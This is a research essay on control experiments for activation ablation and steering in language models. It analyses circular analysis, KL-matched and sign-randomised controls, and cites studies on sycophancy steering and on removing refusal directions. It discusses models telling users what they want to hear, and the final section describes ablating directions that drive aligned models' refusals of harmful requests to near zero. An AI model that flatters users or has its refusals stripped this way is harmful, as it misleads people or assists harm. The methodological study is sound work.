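- **A difference between two inputs of the same stance.** Both inputs treat chess as a sport, but they differ in other ways. This tests whether the local direction works because it carries the wording of its own example.
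- **A direction from a paraphrase.** The researcher takes the Yes-minus-No difference from "Would you call chess a sport?" and ablates it for "Is chess a sport?" This removes the explanation that the local direction fits only the exact text it came from. Unlike the other two, this ablation should still work if the claim is true.

The same-stance control can also test for the effect of the answer word. "Is chess a sport?" answered Yes and "Is it wrong to call chess a sport?" answered No express the same view, so their difference includes Yes versus No but not the stance. The form of the answer can matter a great deal. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering with mean difference vectors to steering with random vectors of the same length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original way of encoding the answers and 0.00 with a reversed encoding. The zero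 average could result from opposite effects cancelling out, but success in one format doesn't guarantee success in another.

A small example shows how the three controls work together. Suppose the two versions of the chess pair differ by 3 along a stance axis shared by all examples, by 2 along a stance axis specific to chess, and by 2 along an axis specific to this question's wording. The tomato pair differs by the same amounts, but has its own specific stance axis and wording axis. The paraphrase shares both stance axes with the chess pair but has its own wording axis. The same-stance difference lies entirely along the chess pair's wording axis.

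The tomato difference has a squared length of 3² + 2² + 2² = 17 and a dot product of 9 with the chess difference. Ablating it therefore removes 9/17 of the shared stance difference and leaves 47%. The paraphrase has a dot product of 9 + 4 = 13, so it leaves 4/17, or 24%, of both stance differences.

| Direction ablated | Shared stance left | Chess-specific stance left | Wording left |
|---|---|---|---|
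| The pair's own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| From another example | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| From two inputs of the same stance | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| From a paraphrase | 24% | 24% | 100% |

If the second answer depends only on the chess-specific axis, ablating the pair's own (local) direction or the paraphrase direction shrinks the gap, but the gap remains after ablating the same-stance direction or the direction from another example. If the answer depends on wording, ablating the same-stance direction closes the gap and ablating the paraphrase direction does not reduce it. If it depends on the shared axis, ablating the direction from another example also closes about half of the gap. Ablating the local direction closes the gap completely in all three cases, so that result cannot distinguish them.

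Real differences won't separate this neatly. Two inputs with the same stance may differ in wording in other ways than the Yes and No versions do, so a researcher should try several such pairs. The paraphrase may also share content other than stance with the original. If answering Yes makes the model represent physical effort, it will probably do so for both wordings, and the results will look like evidence of a chess-specific stance. Testing this requires a same-stance pair in which only one input mentions physical effort.

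The test is still worth running when the directions from the original and paraphrased prompts have a low cosine similarity, because differently worded prompts in Braun's steering experiments also gave distinct directions with similar effects.

### When one item supplies both the direction and the score

The paraphrase control also deals with circular analysis, a problem known from brain imaging. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines it as analysis whose assumptions distort its results. The common form is "double dipping", in which researchers choose what to analyse using the same data they then analyse. Of 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one case of double dipping.

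Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects. They used all the data to select small volumes of the brain that responded differently between conditions, then split the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they used separate data for the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, so only the effect of object type was real, and the circular analysis had exaggerated it.

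They also point out that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can separate 100 points into two classes, even if both classes come from the same distribution. A local direction is a more extreme case because it separates only two points in thousands of dimensions. The difference vector always separates them, whether they differ in stance or only in punctuation.

Their remedy is to select on one set of data and test on another, such as odd-numbered and even-numbered scanning runs. Splitting by run doesn't help with a language model, because running the model again on the same text produces practically the same activations, whereas each brain scan contains fresh noise. The second set of data has to come from different text, such as a paraphrase.

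Using data twice is not always a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues against the general claim that it invalidates statistical inference, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn against it only when the result would depend on the selection even if there were no real effect. In an ablation study, whether it is a problem depends on what the researcher claims. If a researcher takes u_i from a pair and scores the gap between the same two versions, the gap can close by construction. This is fine for checking the code, but it is a serious problem if the researcher then compares that result with the global mean and concludes that the model has an example-specific stance direction. Choosing the layer where the local direction works best and reporting its effect there on the same items adds a second circular step.

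The main comparison in the Minerva study avoids this circularity because neither the matrix J nor the false word depended on the answer that the annotators scored. J came from Wikipedia, and the false word came from the person who wrote the prompt. Davide and Collovà acknowledge that another part of the study is partly circular. They set a threshold using 18 pairs of prompts and then used it to classify a larger set that included those pairs.

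A fairer test of a local stance direction compares the paraphrase direction with the direction from another example, because neither comes from the item being scored. In the chess example, removing the paraphrase direction leaves 24% of the chess-specific stance difference, while removing the direction from another example leaves 100%. Both ablations should also remove the same length from the activation, since a direction from the same topic will often overlap more with the activation and would otherwise remove more of it.

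## Sycophancy steering at equal disturbance

Interventions that change an activation by the same length can disturb the model's output by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore compared directions at equal disturbance, measured on text unrelated to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested a global mean direction g for resisting sycophancy against random, PCA and sign-randomised directions.

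The overlap between the controls and g also applies to an ablation study, but the effect sizes don't, because their study adds vectors instead of ablating them.

The main test used layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and 128 two-choice items. Luo and colleagues added c times a direction to every token after the prompt and measured the average rise in the log-odds of the non-sycophantic answer. Adding g raised them by 4.23.

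### Equal length does not mean equal disturbance

To measure the disturbance, Luo and colleagues ran the model on neutral prompts with and without the added vector and averaged the KL divergence between the two sets of word probabilities over 16 tokens:

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p contains the unmodified model's probabilities and p′ the steered model's. For each direction, they searched for a strength c that put κ between 0.09 and 0.11. The search used only neutral prompts, so it could not favour strengths that worked well on sycophancy.

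For a small push along a unit vector v, the disturbance is approximately

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the activation. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 1 for another. At equal length, the first direction produces four times the KL divergence of the second. To make them equal, its strength c must be half as large.

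The same push changes a behaviour score s by about c(v·∇s), where the gradient ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, a direction has a large effect only if it changes the behaviour a lot relative to how much it changes the output in general. Matching lengths instead lets vᵀFv vary, so a direction could have the largest effect simply because the model is sensitive to it.

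KL matching is harder to apply to ablation. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so neutral prompts receive the same change as the test items. Ablation removes a component of length |h·u|, which may be near zero on neutral text and large on questions about the stance. The KL divergence on neutral text could therefore be tiny even if the ablation severely disturbed the test items. Other yes/no questions, where the direction is active but the answer should stay the same, would give a better measure of disturbance. The researcher would also have to scale the control's change until its KL divergence matched the ablation's, which turns the control into steering, just as matching by removed length does.

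### The result for Qwen3-14B

Luo and colleagues drew 320 directions from each of the three control families. The PCA directions came from the space spanned by the top eight principal axes of the activations.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that matched or beat g's 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with g | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
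| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

They had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so g passed against the random and PCA families but not against the sign-randomised one.

The random family is the easiest to beat, but its average effect was still 1.12, or 26.5% of the effect of g. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely draws, so their effects would cancel on average if the score responded in proportion to the push. The average of 1.12 must therefore come from a response that doesn't depend on the sign of the push. For example, if the model starts out strongly favoring the sycophantic answer, any disturbance that weakens its lean toward either answer would raise the score.

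Adding g changed the log-odds by +4.23, and adding −g at the same KL divergence changed them by −3.90. If general disturbance contributed the same amount x to both results, then x = (4.23 − 3.90)/2, or about 0.17. Nearly all of the effect reverses with the sign of g, which is good evidence that it depends on the direction. The 26.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that general disturbance accounts for that share of g's effect.

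*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found a similar shift with a single random direction orthogonal to the fitted one. In 100 matched runs of an OLMo model, the random direction lowered the share of outputs in a category labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two greatest strengths reported. Relative to the random direction, the fitted direction still raised this share by 23.7 points at the lower of those strengths and lowered it by 17.8 points when reversed. Comparing only with the unsteered model would understate the increase and overstate the decrease.

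The PCA family overlaps heavily with g. If g lay entirely within the space of the top eight axes, its cosine with a random direction in that space would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value of 0.338 implies that about 91% of the squared length of g lies in that space. These controls therefore partly reproduce the treatment, and to outperform them, g had to point in a better direction within the space where the model's activations vary most.

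### How many draws a p-value needs

Luo and colleagues calculated the p-value for each family as

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control draws and k is the number with an effect at least as large as that of g. Counting g itself adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator, so p can never fall below 1/(B + 1), however strong the effect.

Testing three families also gives three chances of a false positive. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, without letting any corrected value fall below the one before it. An initial run used 100 draws per family, so the smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, or 0.030, and no result could have passed a threshold of 0.01.

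B must be at least 300 for 3/(B + 1) to fall below 0.01. With 320 draws, the random and PCA families each had p = 1/321, which the correction raised to 3/321 = 0.0094. The sign-randomised family had k = 4, so p = 5/321 = 0.0156, which the correction left unchanged because it was the largest of the three.

This failure was narrow. With the other two families unchanged, the result would have been 3/321, a pass, if only two draws had been as strong as g. If the true rate is 4 in 320, another set of 320 draws would contain two or fewer about one time in four. More draws would make the estimate more stable, but a small number of test items would still limit how precisely the study measures the effect of any one direction.

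### Why flipped labels keep so much of the direction

On average over many draws, random signs cancel whatever the pairs have in common, because s and −s are equally likely. A single draw can still point strongly towards g or away from it.

The derivation starts with the sum Σ ε_i d_i, in which each pair's difference d_i has a random sign ε_i, before scaling to length one. Its component along g is Σ ε_i (d_i·g). The signs are independent and average zero, so the cross terms vanish and the average square of this component is Σ (d_i·g)². By the same argument, the average squared length of the whole sum is Σ ‖d_i‖². Dividing the typical component by the typical length gives the expected spread of the cosine between s and g:

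A_s = √( Σ (d_i·g)² / Σ ‖d_i‖² )

Luo and colleagues call this ratio A, with a subscript to distinguish it from the average cosine A between local directions. The number of pairs does not appear in the ratio, so collecting more pairs will not by itself make the controls less aligned with g.

The square of A_s is also the share of the pairs' total squared difference that ablating g would remove. For the Qwen3-14B pairs A_s was 0.606, so ablating g would remove about 37% of that total at this layer. As the pairs agree more on a shared stance axis, this share grows and each sign-randomised control retains more of that axis. The control is therefore least able to isolate the stance when the evidence for a shared stance direction is strongest.

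The four-dimensional example from earlier shows how this happens. Each pair differs by 3 on the shared stance axis and by 4 on an axis of its own, and with very many pairs g is just the shared axis. If we flip the signs of n such pairs at random and add them, the differences on the pairs' own axes combine to a length of 4√n whatever the signs are, because they lie on n different axes. On the shared axis, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel but leave a surplus of about √n, as in a long series of coin tosses. The shared part of the sum is therefore about 3√n, still three-quarters of the length of the rest.

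In this example A_s is 0.6, and about 22% of sign-randomised directions have a cosine of at least 0.5 with g. The real pairs had almost the same A_s, and 25.3% of their sign-randomised directions reached that threshold. About one in twenty had a cosine above 0.9. The four draws that beat g had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80, so all four pointed largely along g.

Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation for three sets of contrast pairs at seven layers each, simulating 4,000 sign-randomised directions per case. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A_s predicted it with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075. The pairs came from two related series of Qwen models, so results may differ for other models. Computing both numbers requires only the stored activations, so any ablation study that uses this control can report them with little extra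 computation.

The p-value is still valid when retained alignment is high. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the labels carried no information, each pair would have been as likely to produce −d_i as d_i. Under that assumption, g is one more random labelling, and the p-value is the chance that it would rank so high. But failing the test cannot show that the stance is irrelevant, because the strongest controls also contain it.

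Even passing this control would not have distinguished resistance to sycophancy from a general preference for "No". In every pair used to build g, the positive answer began with "No" and the negative answer with "Yes", so flipping a pair's sign flips the word along with the stance. The study therefore included users who were right as well as users who were wrong.

### Directions that only partly match g

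Because steering with each direction produced the same KL divergence, Luo and colleagues could plot each direction's effect against its cosine with g. The table gives the average effect for groups of directions from all three families.

| Average cosine with g | Average effect | Share of g's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.4 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.7 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 1.1 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 1.2 | 29% |
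| 0.12 | 2.3 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.1 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.6 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 3.8 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.1 | 97% |
| 1.00 (g itself) | 4.2 | 100% |

A direction's effect rises steadily with its cosine with g, with a rank correlation of 0.94 among the sign-randomised directions and 0.84 among the PCA ones. Most of the rise occurs at low cosines. A direction with a cosine of 0.30 has 73% of the effect of g and would beat 95% of the random family. Beating random directions therefore shows that g is better than an unrelated direction, but many quite different directions would pass the same test. The families differ in more than their alignment with g, so the table does not prove that alignment causes the larger effect.

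KL matching itself may explain some of this. Suppose a control consists of 0.30 of g plus a remainder that doesn't affect sycophancy, and that the output is ten times less sensitive to the remainder than to g. The search then has to increase c to reach the same KL divergence, which enlarges the part along g as well. With q = 0.1 for the relative sensitivity, the earlier formula gives a control with cosine ρ the following share of g's effect:

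ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)q)

This gives 71% at a cosine of 0.30, 87% at 0.49 and 95% at 0.69, close to the measured 73%, 85% and 91%. The value of q is a guess chosen to fit, and the calculation ignores the general disturbance described above. But it does show that partly aligned controls can become much stronger once they have the same KL divergence as the treatment. At equal length, the same formula for small pushes would give a control with a cosine of 0.30 only 30% of the effect.

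Ablation has no such adjustment. If two versions of a pair differ by δ along g, ablating a direction whose cosine with g is ρ removes ρ²δ of that difference, which is 9% at a cosine of 0.30 and 81% at 0.90. Averaged over the three families in this study, the share would be about 0.02% for random directions, 11% for PCA directions and 33% for sign-randomised ones. A control with a cosine of 0.30 would therefore reproduce much less of the treatment's effect in an ablation study than it did here. The typical sign-randomised direction would still remove a third of the shared stance difference, so a sizeable drop in that arm would not be surprising.

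### The test of the worst-affected items

An average effect can hide items that move the wrong way. Luo and colleagues therefore ranked each direction's 128 effects and compared the seventh smallest, which is roughly the fifth percentile. They required g to beat all three families on both this number and the average.

For g, the seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering made at least seven items noticeably more sycophantic. The Holm-corrected p-values were 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79 against the random, PCA and sign-randomised families. Undoing the correction shows that 310 of the 320 random directions did at least as well as g on this measure.

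The direction g may fail this test because it is stronger than the random directions, even if what it changes is specific to sycophancy. A direction with a large average effect may also have widely spread effects on single items, whereas a random direction that changes almost nothing does little harm. Knowing about the failure is useful to anyone who wants to steer a model safely, but it is weak evidence about whether g carries the stance.

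The study also never measured the test's power, meaning how often it would detect a direction that really is specific. It did so only for the average effect, using artificial directions with a known cosine t to the gradient ∇s:

| Cosine with the gradient (t) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

This check counted a direction as detected if it usually exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families, with 100 draws in each. Only t = 0.20 met that standard. The cosine of g with the gradient is 0.154, so the check missed artificial directions about as well aligned with the behaviour as g is. The controls that overlap with g cause most of the difficulty. An effect of only 2.78 is enough to exceed all 320 random directions in the main test, and a direction reaches that effect at a t between 0.05 and 0.07.

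### Positive controls

A negative result means little if no direction could pass the test. Luo and colleagues later ran a positive control, switching from English to French, for which they expected a strong and specific direction. They also included detoxification as a harder comparison. These tests used 512 items and 999 draws per family, so the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/1000.

| Model | Task | Average effect | 26th-smallest effect of 512 | Passed every test |
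|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | English to French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | English to French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Detoxification | 1.12 | −0.29 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Detoxification | 2.65 | 0.61 | Yes |

A real direction can therefore pass on both the average and the worst-affected items. However, none of the three passes held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed slight violations of the exchangeability assumption.

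The sign-randomised family also differed, because Luo and colleagues gave exactly eight pairs a plus and eight a minus in each block of 16 instead of choosing every sign independently. In the four-dimensional example, this would remove the surplus of √n and so cancel the shared stance axis completely. Real pairs vary, so some alignment probably remains, but these controls should resemble the treatment less than those in the sycophancy test did. The positive controls therefore do not show that a direction could pass against controls with independently chosen signs.

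Balanced signs seem useful for an ablation study because they keep the same pairs while removing much of what the control is supposed to lack. But the real labelling gives every pair a plus, so it isn't one of the balanced labellings, and g can no longer be treated as one more random draw. A researcher could use balanced signs to estimate how much a direction built from the same pairs disturbs the stance, and independent signs to compute the p-value.

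The sycophancy effect did not transfer reliably to new data. On 1,024 items made from fact-checking claims, a newly built direction raised the log-odds in Qwen3-14B by 0.37, but the change in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no reliable effect on either measure, and in Gemma-3-27B the log-odds moved slightly the wrong way.

### Controls that average zero

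*How Far Can You Steer?* appears to contradict these results, because its controls all had average gains close to zero, compared with 0.124 for its fitted global mean directions. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Gain is the change in the probability of the intended answer, so it isn't on the same scale as a change in log-odds.

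The study steered towards and away from each behaviour. It chose the strength that gave the largest gain while keeping losses on three capability tests within a set limit, which produced 109 different settings. At each setting, it drew 20 directions for each of three controls. One of these, label shuffling, is the same as sign randomisation. The KL matching used 48 prompts from the other six behaviours and succeeded in 94.7% of attempts overall, but in only 82% for Mistral 7B.

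Part of the contradiction comes from how the two studies count effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* averages over steering towards and away from a behaviour, and when steering away it counts a fall in the behaviour's probability as a gain. If disturbance raises the probability of sycophancy by 0.05 in both directions, it counts as +0.05 when steering towards sycophancy and −0.05 when steering away, and the two cancel. An average near zero therefore does not rule out general disturbance in either direction. Luo and colleagues measured their controls in one direction only, so the same kind of disturbance stayed visible as an average effect of 1.12.

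Cancellation also affects the sign-randomised family. Because s and −s are equally likely, strongly aligned draws raise the gain about as often as they lower it, so the family can average zero even if many of its members are close copies of the fitted direction. The relevant measure is how often the fitted direction beats the strongest draws. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports how often it exceeded the 97.5th percentile of each family.

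| Model | Settings | Random, equal length | Sign-randomised, equal length | Random, equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 91% | 53% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24 | 100% | 79% | 83% |
| All | 109 | 96% | 72% | 84% |

In every model except Llama 2, the sign-randomised directions were the hardest to beat, even though their average gain was between −0.011 and 0.009. Random directions were also harder to beat when matched on KL divergence than when matched on length, as expected if the model is unusually sensitive to the fitted directions.

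With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile normally falls between the strongest and second-strongest draws. A random direction from the control family would exceed it between 1/21 and 2/21 of the time, or about 5% to 10%. The paper therefore treats these percentages as descriptive, not as significance tests. The smallest possible p-value, from beating all 20 draws, is 1/21, or 0.048, and correcting for three families raises it to 0.143.

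A control can also look weaker than it is when only a few directions are drawn. In the sycophancy test on Qwen3-14B, 4 of 320 sign-randomised directions were as strong as g. A sample of 20 from that family would include no direction that strong about 78% of the time, so a direction that failed the stricter test would usually have beaten all 20 draws. The fitted directions in *How Far Can You Steer?* exceeded their threshold in 72% of settings. Both results are consistent with a fitted direction that is much stronger than a typical control but not clearly stronger than the sign-randomised directions most aligned with it.

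The remaining disagreement is over how to interpret label shuffling, which *How Far Can You Steer?* describes as destroying the direction's semantic alignment. That is true of the family's average, but the cosines from Qwen3-14B suggest it is often false for single draws. The paper does not report cosines for its own controls. If they resembled those in Qwen3-14B, a set of 20 draws would have about a 62% chance of including at least one with a cosine above 0.9. Reporting each control's effect next to its cosine would show whether the settings where the fitted direction lost, which include nearly half of the Llama 3.1 settings, were ones where a control happened to point in nearly the same direction.

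*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar control, the difference of means between randomly divided groups of examples. It compares methods over a range of strengths because side effects generally grow with the intended effect. A comparison at one KL divergence, like the one on Qwen3-14B, can't show whether the directions would rank differently at another.

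### Scrambled labels in an ablation study

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a scrambled-label control with ablation. Models answered multiple-choice questions with an added statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, the statement raised the rate of choosing that option by 63.8 percentage points, but the model's explanations almost never mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the explanations still depended on which option the expert had named.

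The fitted direction for each item was the difference between the typical activations for two named options, estimated from other items. It recovered the named option very well, accounting for about 95% of the variation in the relevant differences on test items. Eftekharizadeh ablated it at one layer, at the token where the model is about to answer, and measured the change in word probabilities just before the explanation. The ablation changed these probabilities only 0.28% as much as changing the option in the expert's sentence did.

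The effect was small, but it was larger than that of a random direction drawn to favour the axes along which activations vary most. This was true even though the length removed by the random ablation was about 1.9 times that removed by the fitted one. With only that control, the result would have looked specific to the expert's choice.

For the second control, Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options for each item and repeated the whole fitting procedure. Ablating these scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The removed length was 0.83 to 1.04 times that of the fitted direction, so a difference in size cannot explain the result. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that a control must reproduce reliably less than half of the effect, and concluded that the evidence did not establish a causal role for the named option.

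As before, retained alignment complicates this conclusion. The scrambled directions come from the same activation differences as the fitted direction, so some may still point partly along it. In that case, part of the 61% to 76% comes from removing some of the fitted direction itself. Otherwise, most of the effect comes from removing any direction that this procedure produces, whatever its labels. The cosine between each scrambled direction and the fitted one would help distinguish the two explanations.

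## Random controls for one removed direction and for many

Researchers who remove k fitted directions usually compare the result with removing k random ones. In a space of D dimensions, removing k random directions takes away k/D of an activation's squared length on average. One random direction in a large model therefore removes almost nothing, while several hundred in a small model remove most of the activation. Depending largely on how many directions a study removes, the control can be too weak to be a useful test, or so destructive that removing the fitted directions can't have a larger effect.

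### A model that asks a question back

*From Behavior to Mechanism*, by Ali Jalal-Kamali, compares one fitted direction with one random direction. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly unsuitable premise, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model asked for clarification 42 times and gave a substantive answer 58 times. Asking for clarification is close to taking a stance, because the model holds off instead of going along with the request. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

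Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction on 50 of the requests. He averaged the activations at the last prompt token in layer 40 over the requests that led to a clarifying question, subtracted the average over the rest and scaled the result to length one. This is a global mean direction, although it comes from two groups of different requests instead of contrast pairs. He projected it out at all 80 layers while the model answered the other 50 requests. He then swapped the halves and repeated the experiment, so he never tested a direction on requests he had used to fit it.

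| Direction ablated | Test half | Clarifying questions (of 50) | Labels that changed | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 21 | – | – |
| Fitted | First | 9 | 16 | 50 |
| Random | First | 19 | 4 | 42 |
| None | Second | 23 | – | – |
| Fitted | Second | 5 | 18 | 50 |
| Random | Second | 23 | 0 | 44 |

The two directions, fitted on different requests, had a cosine of 0.82. If both contain independent errors of similar size, each has a cosine of about √0.82, or 0.91, with the direction that unlimited data would give. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual requests. Directions fitted by regularised regression separated the test requests about as well, but the two had a cosine of only 0.29 with each other.

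The random ablation changed the wording of 86 texts. The model always chose its most probable next word, so these changes came from the ablation and not from sampling. They confirm that the random ablation was running and affected the output, which the unchanged counts of 19 and 23 could not have established. Rewording usually left the label the same, since 4 of the 86 texts changed label, or about 5%. At that rate, the 100 texts reworded under the fitted ablation would have produced about 5 changed labels. There were 34, and 32 of them went from asking back to answering.

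However, the fitted ablation changed every text, so the number of changed texts can't measure how much further it disturbed the model. Ablating a random direction in this model's 8,192 dimensions removes about 0.012% of an activation's squared length. Jalal-Kamali doesn't report how much ablating the fitted direction removed.

The fitted direction may also represent how ambiguous a request is. A classifier trained on the activations of a 1B Llama model, which had written none of the responses, separated the two groups of requests with an accuracy of 0.72 (0.5 is chance), compared with a best result of 0.87 for the 70B model. Part of the difference between the groups is therefore in the requests themselves, and removing the direction could lead the model to treat an ambiguous request as clear. Testing this would require a direction fitted to ambiguous and clear requests that the model handles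 in the same way, because a random direction cannot test it.

### What one random direction leaves open

Jalal-Kamali tested the drops with McNemar's test and obtained p-values of 0.004 and 0.0000076. These compare the fitted ablation with no ablation, and they take into account only the uncertainty from having 50 requests in each half. A different random direction might have given a different control result. If σ is the standard deviation of the effect between test items and τ is the standard deviation between random directions, the error in the difference between fitted and random arms is roughly

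√(σ²/N + τ²/B)

for N test items and B random directions. More requests shrink only the first term. With a single random direction, a researcher can't estimate τ at all, and a test that ranks the fitted direction among the random ones can't give a p-value below 1/2.

This probably matters little for the comparison in Llama, where nearly every random direction removes a negligible amount. It matters more when the researcher matches the removed length, because every random direction then makes a substantial change. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) includes a length-matched control for Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. Ablating the fitted axis had an effect of +15.22 percentage points. Twenty random directions, rescaled to remove the same length at each token, had an average effect of −1.88 points with a standard deviation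 of 3.56, and none had as large an effect as the fitted axis.

Any one of those draws could easily have landed anywhere between −9 and +5 points. An effect of 15 points is clearly outside that range, but an effect of 5 would not be. A researcher who found an effect of 5 points and drew a single control at −5 would report a difference of 10 points, when the average control would give about 7.

Averaging over many models and behaviours reduces this variation. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* repeated its main steering comparison with five random draws, and the average standardised effect in the original answer format stayed between 4.84 and 5.06. One draw would have been enough to estimate that average, but it might not have been enough for a single model or behaviour.

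### Fifteen prompts and five random directions

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) used more random directions but far fewer test items. The study concerns empathy rather than a stance, but it uses the same ablation as Jalal-Kamali, removing one direction from every layer and token. Jisun fitted one direction for recognising what another person is going through and a second for responding with feeling. As a control, Jisun ran five random ablations, averaged their results for each prompt, and compared that average with the fitted ablation on the same prompt. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 7.

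With 15 prompts, ablating either direction in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B changed the rating for understanding by between −0.16 and 0.00 relative to the floor. Jisun notes that 15 prompts could not reveal effects smaller than about one point, so these results rule out only a large effect. Using five random directions reduced the second term in the formula above, but the first stayed large because there were so few prompts.

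Gemma-2-9B was the exception, because ablating the recognition direction lowered its rating by 0.53 points. When Jisun repeated the test with 50 prompts, the drop shrank to 0.40 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.51). Some shrinkage is expected when a researcher remeasures the largest of several noisy results. A steering effect in Llama also shrank, from 1.38 points with 8 prompts to 0.62 with 50.

The effect in Gemma was clearly larger than in the random controls, but much of it came from shorter answers. The fitted ablation cut the average response from 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o gave longer responses higher ratings. After Jisun adjusted for length and for differences between prompts, the drop in the rating was 0.13, and its interval included zero. With a separate classifier that reads only the first 64 tokens, the drop was 0.20 before the adjustment and 0.19 after it (on a scale from 0 to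 2), so length doesn't explain the whole effect. Studies of stance can have the same problem if the judge rates brief answers as less firm.

In a steering test, Jisun also measured how much an intervention changed the text, using the cosine similarity between the meanings of two responses instead of counting altered ones. Random vectors scaled to the usual spread of activations along them left the text almost the same, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, while the fitted recognition vectors lowered the similarity to between 0.78 and 0.83. Random vectors of the same length as the recognition vectors changed the text about as much as they did. The amount of change therefore depended on the size of the intervention, not on what the vectors represented. Size may also explain the difference between 50 changed texts and 42 or 44 in Jalal-Kamali's ablations.

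### Removing many directions from a shift

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, removed up to 50 directions at once. The study compares language models before and after alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's, then found the principal axes of these differences. Nakamura measured refusal on 100 other requests. The control removed the same number of random directions at the same layers.

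| Directions removed (k) | Llama-3.1-8B refusals, principal | Llama-3.1-8B refusals, random | Qwen2.5-7B refusals, principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

Gemma-2-9B needed the fewest directions removed. Removing one cut its refusal rate from 99% to almost zero, while removing three random directions left Gemma at 99% and Qwen at 95%. The number of directions that refusal depends on differs at least tenfold between models of similar size, so the study does not establish a general number.

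In Llama, the refusal rate was 80% with three principal directions removed (k = 3), rose to 92% with five and fell to 66% with ten. Some of the rise may be noise, since the 95% intervals for k = 3 (71% to 87%) and k = 5 (85% to 96%) overlap slightly. At k = 5 the principal and random arms differed by only one refusal in 100, so a researcher who tested only that value would have concluded that the shift had no special role, whereas testing only k = 20 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

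Nakamura also removed the first five directions one at a time. Removing the first left refusals at 84%, removing the second left them at 99%, and removing any of the others left them at 94%. The rebound between k = 3 and k = 5 must come from removing the fourth and fifth directions. Nakamura attributes it to removing the first direction together with the inert second one and a weak one, but the ablation at k = 3 had already removed the first two. The fourth and fifth may work against refusal once the first three are gone, so that removing them restores some of it. Whatever the cause, the size of a principal component was a poor guide to its effect, and testing each direction separately did not predict the effect of removing several.

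Refusals fell to 87% with 20 random directions removed but were at 95% with 50 removed. Fifty random directions remove more of the activation on average, so the amount removed can't explain the dip. It could come from the particular draw or set of prompts, and Nakamura gives no range across draws for these values. The dip of 10 points is nearly as large as the 12-point drop from the first principal direction, so the result at k = 1 in Llama is much less secure than the one at k = 20.

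The low refusal rates at large k could also reflect incoherent output. Nakamura counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of 15 phrases, so incoherent text would usually count as no refusal. A language model checked the labels for Llama, but only with no ablation and with three or five directions removed, where refusals were still common. The study reports no perplexity or other measure of general damage at k = 20 or 50. Removing random directions can't substitute for such a measure, because it disturbs the model much less.

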